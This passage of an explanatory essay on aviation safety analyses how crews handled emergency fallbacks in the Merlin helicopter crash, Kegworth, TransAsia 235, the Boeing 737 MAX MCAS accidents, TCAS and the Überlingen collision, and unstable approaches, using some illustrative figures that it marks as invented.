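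The plan to continue to the ship and make a running landing did not depend on the diagnosis being correct. If engines 1 and 3 had failed, the crew would have needed a running landing to get down on the remaining engine. If they were healthy, the crew would have landed with all three engines running and learned of their mistake on the deck. Continuing to the ship was therefore a fallback procedure, and the crew had already begun it, but the shutdown was safe only if the diagnosis was correct.

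Shutting down the two working engines also created most of the time pressure. Before that, the Merlin could fly, and the crew's time was limited by engine 2's fault and the distance to the ship, but afterwards they had less than two minutes.

Nobody formally challenged the diagnosis. Forces News' *Royal Navy officer who died in Merlin accident named as Lieutenant Rhodri* quotes the Ministry of Defence describing Leyshon as one of his force's most trusted aircraft captains and instructors, and colleagues may be slow to question someone with that standing. LBC reports that the inquiry attributed the lack of challenge to the crew working in isolation. Each person dealt with a separate problem and did not take in what the others had found. Hearing the diagnosis three times in 21 seconds, and then again in a Mayday call, would make it sound settled, although the repetition added no evidence for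 it.

Before turning off the engines, the commander had mentioned shutting them down, so the action was deliberate but based on a wrong belief. LBC's headline that he "accidentally" turned them off is therefore misleading. LBC also leaves out engine 2's automatic shutdown, so it is hard for readers to see why the helicopter lost all its power.

The invented figures suggest how that shutdown could have happened. With all three engines running, the power the rotor needed could fall from 150 units to 120 before engine 2 produced a surplus, because engines 1 and 3 could reduce their combined output by 30 units. With those two off, there was no such margin, so if the pilot lowered the power demand even slightly too far, engine 2 would drive the rotor faster and faster until the engine reached its own speed limit.

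The automatic shutdown at that limit is a fallback that has a clear trigger and requires no diagnosis. It exists because an engine that spins too fast can break apart. Shutting down an engine is a modest loss when all three are running but disastrous when it is the only one. The crew had changed the conditions that made the fallback safe, almost certainly without realising it.

### What a second person's confirmation can catch

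Merlin procedures require a second crew member to confirm any flight-critical switch before anyone moves it. According to UKNIP, the inquiry found that the switches for engines 1 and 3 went directly from FLIGHT to OFF without that confirmation.

Whether the confirmation would have prevented the accident depends on what the second person checked. Psychologists distinguish a slip, in which someone means to do one thing and does another, from a mistake, in which they do what they intended but the intention was wrong. If a commander reaches for the wrong switch once in 100 shutdowns and a colleague catches nine out of ten of these slips, the commander will move the wrong switch only once in 1,000 shutdowns. But the Merlin commander had his hand on the switches he meant to move. A colleague who shared his diagnosis could have agreed that they were the switches for engines 1 and 3 and confirmed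 the shutdown.

To catch a mistake, the second person has to look at the engine as well as the switch. A stopped engine cools and its core slows, while an engine that the controls have throttled back keeps running steadily. Even someone who has already accepted that engine 1 has failed can answer "Is engine 1 still running?" from the instruments in a few seconds. Asking the question would also have brought at least two of the crew back to the same problem.

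Even an ordinary confirmation might have helped, simply because the few seconds it took would have brought the helicopter closer to the ship. However, two people who agree have not necessarily made two independent checks.

### Skill fade and the 44 recommendations

Neither pilot had done enough recent deck landings to meet the currency rules. The commander was also out of date for deck landings with night-vision equipment. The investigators concluded that "skill fade" across the crew had very likely undermined its response to the emergency.

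This is plausible, but the lapsed currency alone is weak evidence for it, because it concerned landing on a ship, which is a different skill from diagnosing an engine fault, where the crew went wrong. Still, pilots who are short of one kind of practice may well be short of others, and a demanding night exercise leaves less attention for an unexpected fault. Skill fade also does not imply that they were poor pilots. In the BBC's *Royal Navy serviceman who died in exercise named*, a senior officer who had flown with Leyshon a few days earlier praised his professionalism. This was a tribute rather than an assessment, but as Kahneman and Klein point out, a professional can be excellent at one task and unpractised at a closely related one.

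The crew were flying that night partly to restore skills they had lost. Deck-landing practice eventually has to happen at sea, but crews can practise engine faults safely in a simulator, where an instructor can make one engine run away and see whether they mistake the other two for the faulty ones.

Mondaq's *Defence Safety Authority Report Into Merlin Mk4 Crash Identifies Chain Of Failures*, a notice that quotes the family's solicitor, reports that a process meant to correct a separate manufacturing defect had overstressed the broken diaphragm. The engine maker, Safran, introduced that process in 2020. Inspectors later examined 117 suspect diaphragms and found potentially dangerous damage in ten. If a helicopter had three diaphragms chosen at random from that group, the chance that at least one was damaged would be about 24 per cent.

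The crew's last fallback, ditching in the sea, partly failed as well. The impact exceeded 10 g, or ten times the force of gravity. The forward flotation bags did not work, and the one on the right side inflated only partly. Leyshon was badly injured and could not get out as the aircraft entered the water, and his life jacket failed to inflate. One rescue boat set off without night-vision equipment, one rescue helicopter had no hoist, and recovering him took almost two hours.

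The inquiry made 44 recommendations, covering engine maintenance, cockpit warnings, pilot training, rescue equipment and crash protection. The one on warnings most directly addresses the crew's misleading picture of the engines. A display that marked engine 2 as producing too much power would have left the crew with little to diagnose. Better training could help crews with other faults that designers have not foreseen.

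### Kegworth and TransAsia 235

Pilots have shut down the wrong engine before, including in aircraft with only two engines. In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 climbing out of London. The aircraft shook, and the pilots smelled smoke. They throttled back the right-hand engine and the symptoms eased, which seemed to confirm that they had found the fault. But they had also disconnected the automatic throttle, which let the damaged left engine settle at slightly lower power. They shut down the right-hand engine about two minutes after the vibration began.

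The left engine kept running during the descent, when the aircraft needed little power. The captain began to review what had happened, but a radio message interrupted him. Some passengers and cabin crew had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. When the pilots needed more power on the approach to East Midlands Airport, the left engine failed at about 900 feet, too low for them to restart the right engine. The aircraft crashed near the village of Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

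On TransAsia Flight 235, in February 2015, the fault was in the automation. The aircraft, a twin-propeller ATR 72, had just taken off from Taipei when a faulty signal caused the automatic system to feather the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that they stopped pulling. The cockpit display correctly indicated the right engine. Within seconds the captain, who was flying, said he would pull back the left throttle. His colleague asked him to wait and cross-check, but he pulled it back anyway and shut down the left engine less than a minute after the warning. He recognised his error just before the aircraft struck a viaduct and fell into a river. Of the 58 people on board, 43 died.

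A correct warning and a spoken request for a cross-check did not prevent the shutdowns. The captain was already acting when the request came, and nothing made him stop. A required confirmation works better if the person moving the lever cannot proceed until the other person has answered.

On the official evidence, Jeju Air Flight 2216, which crashed at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024, does not belong with these cases. The investigators' preliminary report, from January 2025, established that birds had struck both engines but made no finding that the crew shut down the wrong one.

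### When an action becomes irreversible

A pilot can restart a healthy engine, so a shutdown is not irreversible in principle. It becomes irreversible in practice when

*time to notice the mistake + time to undo it > time remaining*

At 35,000 feet, an airline crew may have 20 minutes to restart an engine. The TransAsia captain had about one minute. The Kegworth pilots had plenty of time after shutting down the wrong engine, but they noticed their mistake only when little of it was left, because the damaged engine kept working until they needed it.

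A crew should therefore begin with the actions that are easiest to undo. Continuing to fly leaves every option open as long as the aircraft is under control. Throttling an engine back to idle removes its power, but the pilot can restore it within seconds. Shutting the engine down comes after that, because a restart takes longer and may fail, as it did on the Merlin. Each stage gives the crew another chance to discover a mistake before it becomes hard to reverse.

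A reversible test can also mislead, as it did at Kegworth. The vibration eased when the pilots throttled back the healthy engine, but something else had changed at the same moment. Increasing that engine's power again would have been a better test, because if the vibration had not returned, they would have had reason to suspect the other engine.

### Faults that need a prompt shutdown

Waiting can also kill people. In April 1968 an engine on a BOAC Boeing 707 caught fire just after take-off from Heathrow. The crew missed the step that cuts off fuel to the engine, and fuel continued to feed the fire after they landed. Five of the 127 people on board died. Mechanical damage can be urgent as well. On a small twin-propeller aircraft, a failed engine's propeller may cause so much drag that, until the pilot feathers it, the aircraft cannot climb.

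How sure the crew need to be before shutting down an engine depends on how much harm a delay would do, much as in the decision rule for fallbacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down a working engine causes a loss of 100. If promptly shutting down a failed engine avoids a loss of only 1, the crew should do it only when they are more than 99 per cent sure that they have the right one. If the engine is on fire and prompt action avoids a loss of 50, they need to be only more than 67 per cent sure. One rule about waiting therefore cannot cover both cases.

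A fire warning also usually makes the diagnosis easier. Airliners have separate fire detectors for each engine, and the warning lights up the handle that the pilot has to pull. Low power is more ambiguous, because the cause may lie outside the engine. And if an engine has stopped and is not on fire, waiting another minute to switch it off usually does little harm.

Pilots rarely need to act instantly, even when an engine is on fire. Many airlines tell their pilots to wait until the aircraft is climbing safely through about 400 feet before dealing with an engine fire or failure after take-off. The pilots then confirm each lever or handle together before moving it. This check takes a few seconds, which a fire allows, and gives a second person the chance to notice a hand on the wrong control.

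## The Boeing 737 MAX: a short procedure that depended on recognition

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had an emergency procedure about as short as the one for an engine fire. A crew with an engine fire can see which handle to pull, but nothing in the 737 MAX cockpit indicated which procedure to use. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both cases a false sensor reading caused an automatic system, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The first crew never identified the problem. The second crew identified it and used the right switches, but could not complete the rest of the procedure.

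### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged panel behind the stabiliser, and then adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

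MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019. If the measured angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

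The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to set off MCAS. Boeing intended a warning light to come on when the two disagreed. Because of a software bug, the light worked only if the airline had bought a separate optional feature, which Lion Air had not (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design*, 2019).

Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure as a "runaway stabiliser", a familiar fault. The procedure was to hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, move two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor, and then trim by hand with a wheel. These steps stop the movement whatever is causing it, so Boeing concluded that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. It left the system out of the flight manuals and training, according to Aviation Week's *ET302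 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*.

The procedure was therefore simple in most senses, but it had no clear trigger. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway by continuous nose-down movement. But MCAS stopped after ten seconds, or as soon as the pilot trimmed against it, so it could look like a fault that had gone away. The trim wheel also turns by itself in normal flight, because 737s have long had an automatic trim system, which MCAS extended.

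### Three seconds

Before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing had to rate how dangerous it would be if MCAS operated when it shouldn't. It chose "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed the design's problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

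The rating depended on a quick response from the crew. According to ThePrint, the assumption was that pilots would take one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. This assumption came from the FAA's flight-test guide, which let manufacturers assume that a pilot who feels an abnormal force on the controls will immediately act to remove it, for example by trimming, so the force never lasts long. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for all its models.

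Those few seconds determined how large a failure Boeing's engineers considered. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, and the engineers allowed for only three seconds of movement, or up to 0.81 degrees, according to the Anchorage Daily News. On Ethiopian 302, the first activation lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees, about three times as far. ThePrint reports that the Lion Air pilots took as long as eight seconds to respond with electric trim, long enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser nearly 2.2 degrees.

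The engineers also did not consider repeated activations. If a crew only partly corrects each one, the remaining errors add up. AirInsight reports that the Indonesian investigators found the total could become too large for the elevator to counter, although Boeing had assumed that the control column would always be enough.

### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

The Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor was miscalibrated by about 21 degrees, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*. The day before the accident, another crew flew the aircraft with the same fault. The stick shaker, the stall warning in the control column, ran from takeoff until the end of the flight. After countering MCAS several times with electric trim, the pilots noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches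 to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, which was good evidence that the electric trim was responsible. He turned it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

According to ThePrint, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, 55 times the four seconds that Boeing had allowed. After landing, the captain reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a fault light. But the Indonesian investigators' (KNKT) *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) found the defect entry incomplete. Nobody corrected the fault before the next flight.

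The pilots of Flight 610 had the same false reading, stick shaker and disagreeing instruments. The first officer asked the controller to confirm their altitude, and later their speed. When the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down and the crew trimmed it back. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, but they didn't know the system existed and so had no reason to leave the flaps out. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few activations, when they trimmed too little to recover fully.

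According to a passage from the Indonesian report, reproduced on the blog roy737, the crew reacted to the growing force on the control column and not to MCAS itself. Pilots routinely trim away such a force. Each time the crew did so, the stabiliser stopped moving and the sign of a runaway disappeared, which may have made the cause harder to see. The cutout switches would have ended the cycle at any point in those six minutes, and the previous day's flight showed that the aircraft was controllable afterwards. The crew had enough time to carry out the procedure but did not recognise that they needed it.

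### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian pilots had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. In November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining how a false angle-of-attack reading could move the stabiliser, and the FAA ordered a matching change to the flight manual. Both documents instructed pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The FAA also specified that the cutout switches should stay in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

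The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them in the MAX, and the first officer had 361 in total. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the sequence below. Times are measured from the first MCAS activation. One unit of trim is one degree of stabiliser movement, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Time | Event |
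|---|---|
| 76 seconds before | The left sensor fails just after take-off, and the stick shaker starts |
| 37 seconds before | The autopilot engages at the third attempt, but disconnects after 32 seconds |
| 0 to 9 seconds | MCAS moves the trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 14 seconds | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 22 to 37 seconds | MCAS activates again, and the captain trims for nine seconds, back to 2.3 units |
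| 35 to 38 seconds | The first officer suggests the cutout switches, and the crew use them at 332 knots |
| 81 seconds | The speed passes the aircraft's limit of 340 knots |
| 107 to 116 seconds | The first officer tries the trim wheel and reports that it is not working |
| About 3 min 10 s | The crew restore the electric trim, try the autopilot and trim nose-up briefly |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS activates again and moves the trim from 2.3 to 1.0 units |
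| 3 min 44 s | The recorders stop |

The crew took much longer than four seconds to recognise the problem, but far less time than the Lion Air crew who flew the day before that airline's accident. The cutout worked, and when MCAS commanded trim again five seconds later, the stabiliser did not move.

However, the switches left the stabiliser where it was. The captain had undone the second activation but almost none of the first, so both pilots had to pull hard to keep the nose up. They could now move the stabiliser only with the trim wheel, and the engines were still at take-off power.

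Investigators later tried the same thing in a simulator. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *ET 302 AIB Interim Investigation Report* (2020) gives these results for a trim setting of 2.5 units, close to that of the accident flight:

| Speed | Trim needed to fly hands-off | Turns of the wheel to get there | Could the pilots turn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 knots | 6.8 units | 64.5 | Barely, less than one turn |
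| 250 knots | 6.2 units | 55.5 | No |
| 300 knots | 5.3 units | 42 | No |

The trim wheel was hardest to turn at higher speeds, even though the trim needed less correction at those speeds. Air loads grow with the square of speed, so at 340 knots they are about 2.4 times those at 220. Pulling on the control column also adds to the load on the stabiliser. Boeing calculated that the first officer would have needed to apply 42 to 53 pounds of force to the wheel, and the investigators calculated that he would have needed to turn it about 40 times. At one turn per second, the crew had time for 40 turns in the two and a half minutes before they restored the electric trim, but they probably could not apply the force.

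"Not movable" may be slightly too strong. On a Boeing test rig simulating 340 knots, people could not turn the trim wheel with one hand but could turn it awkwardly with two. But the rig could only reproduce a trim error of up to 1.5 units, and Flight 302's was about 2.5.

Boeing once taught pilots a "roller coaster" technique for turning the trim wheel when the load on the tail made it hard to move. The Air Current's *Vestigial design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* quotes a description of it from a 1982 manual for an earlier 737. The pilots relax their pull to reduce the load on the tail, turn the wheel while it is easier to move, and then pull up again. The aircraft loses height during this manoeuvre, and Flight 302 was only about 1,500 feet above the airfield when the crew used the switches. It later climbed high enough for the technique to be more realistic, but a crew would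 have to know about it and be willing to let the nose drop while several alarms were sounding.

Restoring the electric trim violated the FAA's instruction, but the crew had no other effective way to trim. They may also have wanted the autopilot, which they tried to engage at the same moment. They trimmed only briefly, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time.

A better order of steps would have avoided the problem. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the trim was at 0.4 units after the second MCAS activation, so the captain's nine seconds of trimming recovered about 1.9 units. At that rate, another 12 seconds or so of trimming before using the cutout switches would have removed most of the remaining error. Boeing's bulletin mentioned that pilots could stop and reverse the movement with electric trim, but didn't make this a step to finish before cutout.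 The crew on this flight needed to do it, but pilots who follow a short procedure quickly are likely to skip an optional action.

### Three procedures for one fault

Both accident crews had to choose among several procedures, because the false reading affected other systems as well as MCAS. The BEA's comments on the Ethiopian report describe the required responses to two of the other warnings.

| Sign | Procedure | First actions |
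|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker | Stall recovery | Hold the control column, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, lower the nose |
| "Airspeed disagree" message | Airspeed unreliable | Disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, switch off the flight director, set a fixed pitch and power |
| Stabiliser trimming nose-down by itself | Runaway stabiliser | Hold the control column, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, use the cutout switches, trim by hand |

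In the stall procedure, the pilot lowers the nose, which is the wrong response to MCAS. A pilot who has just felt the stick shaker may also think the nose-down trim is correct. The shaker is meant to startle, and pilots in simulator trials had already struggled with familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms.

All three procedures include disconnecting the autopilot and the automatic throttle, so a crew that could not tell which procedure applied could have started with those two steps. Using the fixed power setting for unreliable airspeed, 80 per cent with the flaps out, would also have helped, because Flight 302 stayed at about 94 per cent and its speed made the trim wheel hard to turn. The Ethiopian crew did neither, and the captain tried repeatedly to engage the autopilot. The BEA thinks the pilots probably never noticed the airspeed message.

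Boeing had not tested this combination. In its simulator trials, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots had no stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. They could feel the control forces and see the trim wheel turning, but had little else to interpret.

The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately allow for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. The crews of all three flights, including the one that landed safely, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that manufacturers consider every alert a failure can produce before relying on pilots to respond quickly, that the FAA develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and that cockpit systems show pilots which action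 comes first when several alerts appear together. A joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out in 2002 that there was no good way to estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

### Would better-trained pilots have coped?

The Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS and listed ten contributing factors, nearly all about Boeing's design, training or information. The NTSB and the BEA both objected. According to SKYbrary, the NTSB accepted in December 2022 that MCAS had started the accident but argued that existing procedures would have let the crew recover. It named the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust as a further cause. The BEA criticised the crew for not carrying out the stall and airspeed procedures before MCAS activated, and for communicating poorly with each other.

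The agencies also disagreed about what the pilots could have known. The NTSB pointed out that Boeing had given airlines the information about MCAS four months before the crash. But Ethiopian Airlines distributed it only through an electronic document system, and the BEA noted that this system could not show whether crews had read or understood it.

There is a good case that the flight was recoverable. Holding the electric trim for longer or reducing power early would have made a large difference, and neither needed unusual skill. None of the agencies was entirely disinterested. The Ethiopian state owns the airline, the NTSB represented the country where Boeing is based, and the BEA is from the home country of Airbus, so it had no obvious reason to protect Boeing.

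Although the flight was recoverable, the design could still have been unsafe. The captain was experienced, and his training records were generally above average. His attempts to use the autopilot also look more reasonable given that the training manual recommended it for reducing workload in an emergency, and Boeing's bulletin described the fault as one that occurred in manual flight. The first officer had very little experience, but he was qualified to fly the aircraft, so a safety assessment had to allow for pilots like him.

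Regulators count a pilot's response as a safeguard, so its reliability is very important. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a false reading sets off MCAS once in a million flights. If 99 crews in 100 respond correctly, there will be one accident in 100 million flights. If only one crew in three does, as on these three flights, there will be one in 1.5 million. Three flights are far too few to estimate the true proportion, but enough to cast serious doubt on 99 per cent. Better training can raise the proportion, but it should not be the only protection against a single broken sensor.

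### What changed

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Boeing had changed MCAS in ways that remove most of the need for rapid recognition. The system now operates only if both sensors agree, so a single bad sensor should no longer set it off. It activates only once in response to a false reading and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column, so a crew that fails to recognise an unwanted activation can still hold the nose up.

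The FAA also required a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure. It covers stabiliser movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement, so it now applies to a fault that stops and starts. Pilots control the pitch and speed, and use electric trim to reduce the force on the control column, before using the cutout switches. The new procedure has more steps, but it makes the last one, trimming by hand, more likely to work. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again, and Aviation Week reported that Boeing's plans included practice with the trim wheel.

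The wider rules have changed more slowly. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. Two years later Congress required Boeing to give the MAX another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Being able to silence these warnings addresses the distraction both crews faced, but pilots must first judge that a warning is false.

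The FAA revised its main rule on system safety in 2024. Under the accompanying guidance, a manufacturer that relies on a crew's action should verify that the crew will receive the necessary indication and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. This is stricter than assuming an immediate response, but "reasonably" still leaves much to judgement. In 2019, HeraldNet's *Safety board* reported a suggestion that manufacturers test their assumptions on regular airline pilots and not only on highly experienced test pilots. Such a trial would be most informative if the regular pilots did not know which failure was coming and had to deal with every alarm it set off.

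## Collision avoidance: following the machine's order or letting it fly

On the 737 MAX, several alarms pointed to different procedures, and the pilots had to work out which one applied. With the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), airline crews don't need to make that diagnosis. The system detects nearby aircraft, calculates when a collision is close and announces the response, such as "climb, climb". Although the procedure has only one step and a clear trigger, pilots often respond late, weakly or not at all, so some aircraft carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

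### How TCAS chooses an order

TCAS works independently of air traffic controllers. About once a second it interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio devices that reply with an identity and a height. From the replies it works out how far away each aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing:

*time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed*

Two jets 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 48 seconds. At cruising height, TCAS gives a traffic warning at about this point, which alerts the pilots but requires no manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also too close in height, TCAS issues an order, officially a "resolution advisory". Both times are shorter at lower heights.

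The formula fails when one aircraft drifts slowly towards another, because they can be dangerously close while the formula still gives a time of several minutes. The designers therefore added a minimum distance. FAA slides also describe a filter that suppresses the order if the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

TCAS then compares a climb with a descent and selects the one that will produce enough vertical distance, between 300 and 700 feet. If both will, it gives priority to the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

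The standard response is to start climbing or descending within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of *g* to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot in level flight who does this changes height by about 710 feet in 35 seconds. The table shows what happens if two aircraft start at the same height and TCAS orders A to climb and B to descend.

| Aircraft A | Aircraft B | Vertical distance after 35 seconds |
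|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | About 1,420 ft |
| Climbs | Stays level | About 710 ft |
| Stays level | Stays level | 0 |
| Descends | Descends | 0 |

If one crew follows its order, that creates enough distance even if the other crew does nothing, but all of that distance disappears if the other crew does the opposite of its order. Descending is a sensible way to avoid an aircraft that is holding its height, but not one that is also descending. A pilot can seldom see in time what the other crew is doing, so good individual judgement is not enough.

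### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders.

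| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS orders a descent |
| 34 | | The pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts down |
| 33 | The copilot points out the order to climb; the captain answers, "He is guiding us down" | |
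| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot points this out too | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

All 71 people died. The investigators found that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. The two TCAS orders would almost certainly have prevented it too if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

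The controller was working alone while a colleague rested. Technicians had taken his visual conflict alert and main telephone system out of service, and he was also handling a late arrival at another airport. He saw the Tupolev begin to descend, believed he had solved the problem and turned to the late arrival. He had also told the Tupolev crew that the traffic was to their right, but the Boeing was to their left.

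The Tupolev captain had some reason to put the controller's instruction ahead of the TCAS order. The aircraft's operations manual gave priority to controllers' instructions and described TCAS as an additional aid. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called it a "backup" to air traffic control. The international rules partly contradicted one another. The crew had also just started descending on the instruction of a controller with a radar screen, and following TCAS would have meant reversing that manoeuvre. The BFU nevertheless concluded that the only correct reaction is to follow the TCAS order, because the pilot has no better basis for a decision.

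The same conflict had nearly caused a worse accident in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people converged. One captain wrongly followed the controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS order to climb. Because it was daylight, he saw the other aircraft just in time to dive beneath it, though the dive injured about 100 people. The Tupolev crew made the same mistake on a dark night and pulled up too late.

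The rule is now explicit. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, advises crews that a TCAS order takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Crews report that they are following a TCAS order, and the controller stops directing them until the conflict is over. Engineers also revised the software, and according to an FAA guide, version 7.1 is better at reversing an order when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. It also replaced the vague "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off".

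### How often pilots follow the order

The most detailed public measurements come from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) covers 1,176 orders that lasted at least eight seconds. The data come from 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, which Michalski and Drozdowski had first analysed in 2020.

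The results depend heavily on the scoring. Under a strict method, which uses only how fast the aircraft is climbing or descending eight seconds after the order, 38 per cent of pilots counted as having followed it and 34 per cent as having gone the opposite way. Under a second method, which allows for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration, the figures were 55 per cent and 1 per cent.

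An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute shows why they differ. If TCAS orders it to level off, and the pilot waits the permitted five seconds and then responds perfectly, it will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds. The strict method can count this as disobedience. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that it overstates the number of opposite responses, so the second method is probably the better guide. It gives these results for the main types of order:

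| Order | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off from a descent | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off from a climb | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

Slow reactions explain only part of this. Of the 35 pilots who had not responded to a climb order after eight seconds, 20 had still not responded after 12, and two had begun to go the wrong way. For the other 13, the order had ended by then.

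Pilots in level flight did worst. Of the 38 that TCAS ordered to climb or descend, only two followed the order properly, and 24 made no measurable response. The group is small, and radar data don't show what the pilots were thinking. But a crew flying level at the height the controller assigned has little reason to suspect a problem, so the order conflicts with their view of the situation.

Orders to level off, which made up 65 per cent of the total, can seem unnecessary for a different reason. TCAS typically issues one when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that height. The pilot already intends to level off and is usually right that the two will pass safely. The order matters when the pilot has misheard the assigned height or set it wrongly, and a pilot who has made that mistake will feel just as confident.

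Pilots also worry about departing from a controller's clearance or explaining themselves to the regulator afterwards, according to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Others doubt that a heavy aircraft near its maximum height can climb. OPSGROUP advises these pilots to follow the order as far as they can, since a weak response is safer than manoeuvring the opposite way. Some crews ignore an order because they can see the other aircraft, but the international pilots' association warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one on the TCAS display, FlightGlobal reports.

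Training probably helps. Another EUROCONTROL study, the *TCAS RA Survey*, found that pilots practised orders to cross through the other aircraft's height only about 30 per cent of the time. In the experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), a training programme was effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Pilots followed the order completely in 68 per cent of runs.

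### The rule to abandon an unstable approach

Crews are much less likely to obey a similar rule for landing. An approach is stable if, by a fixed height, the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed with its flaps and landing gear set. That height is often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach is not stable, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Crews know this fallback well, and they do not need to find out why the approach went wrong.

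A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report found that about 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and that crews abandoned only about 3 per cent of those. At those rates, 10,000 approaches would include 400 unstable ones, and crews would abandon 12 of them. Nearly all the other 388 would end in an uneventful landing.

Pilots who had continued an unstable approach told the project's researchers they had thought the risk was low. They tended to think their airline's limits were unrealistically strict, had discussed the problem less with their colleague, and did not expect managers to object. They also had a fair point that going around has risks of its own. It requires high thrust, a steep climb and several quick changes to the aircraft's settings, and crews seldom practise it outside the simulator. The project found that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome.

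Experience makes this kind of disobedience worse. Suppose one unstable landing in 10,000 ends in an accident (an invented figure). A pilot who makes ten unstable landings a year would go 1,000 years on average before having an accident, and every safe landing would seem to confirm that the limits were too strict. This feedback is rapid but misleading, so it does not meet Kahneman and Klein's condition that it be rapid and unambiguous.

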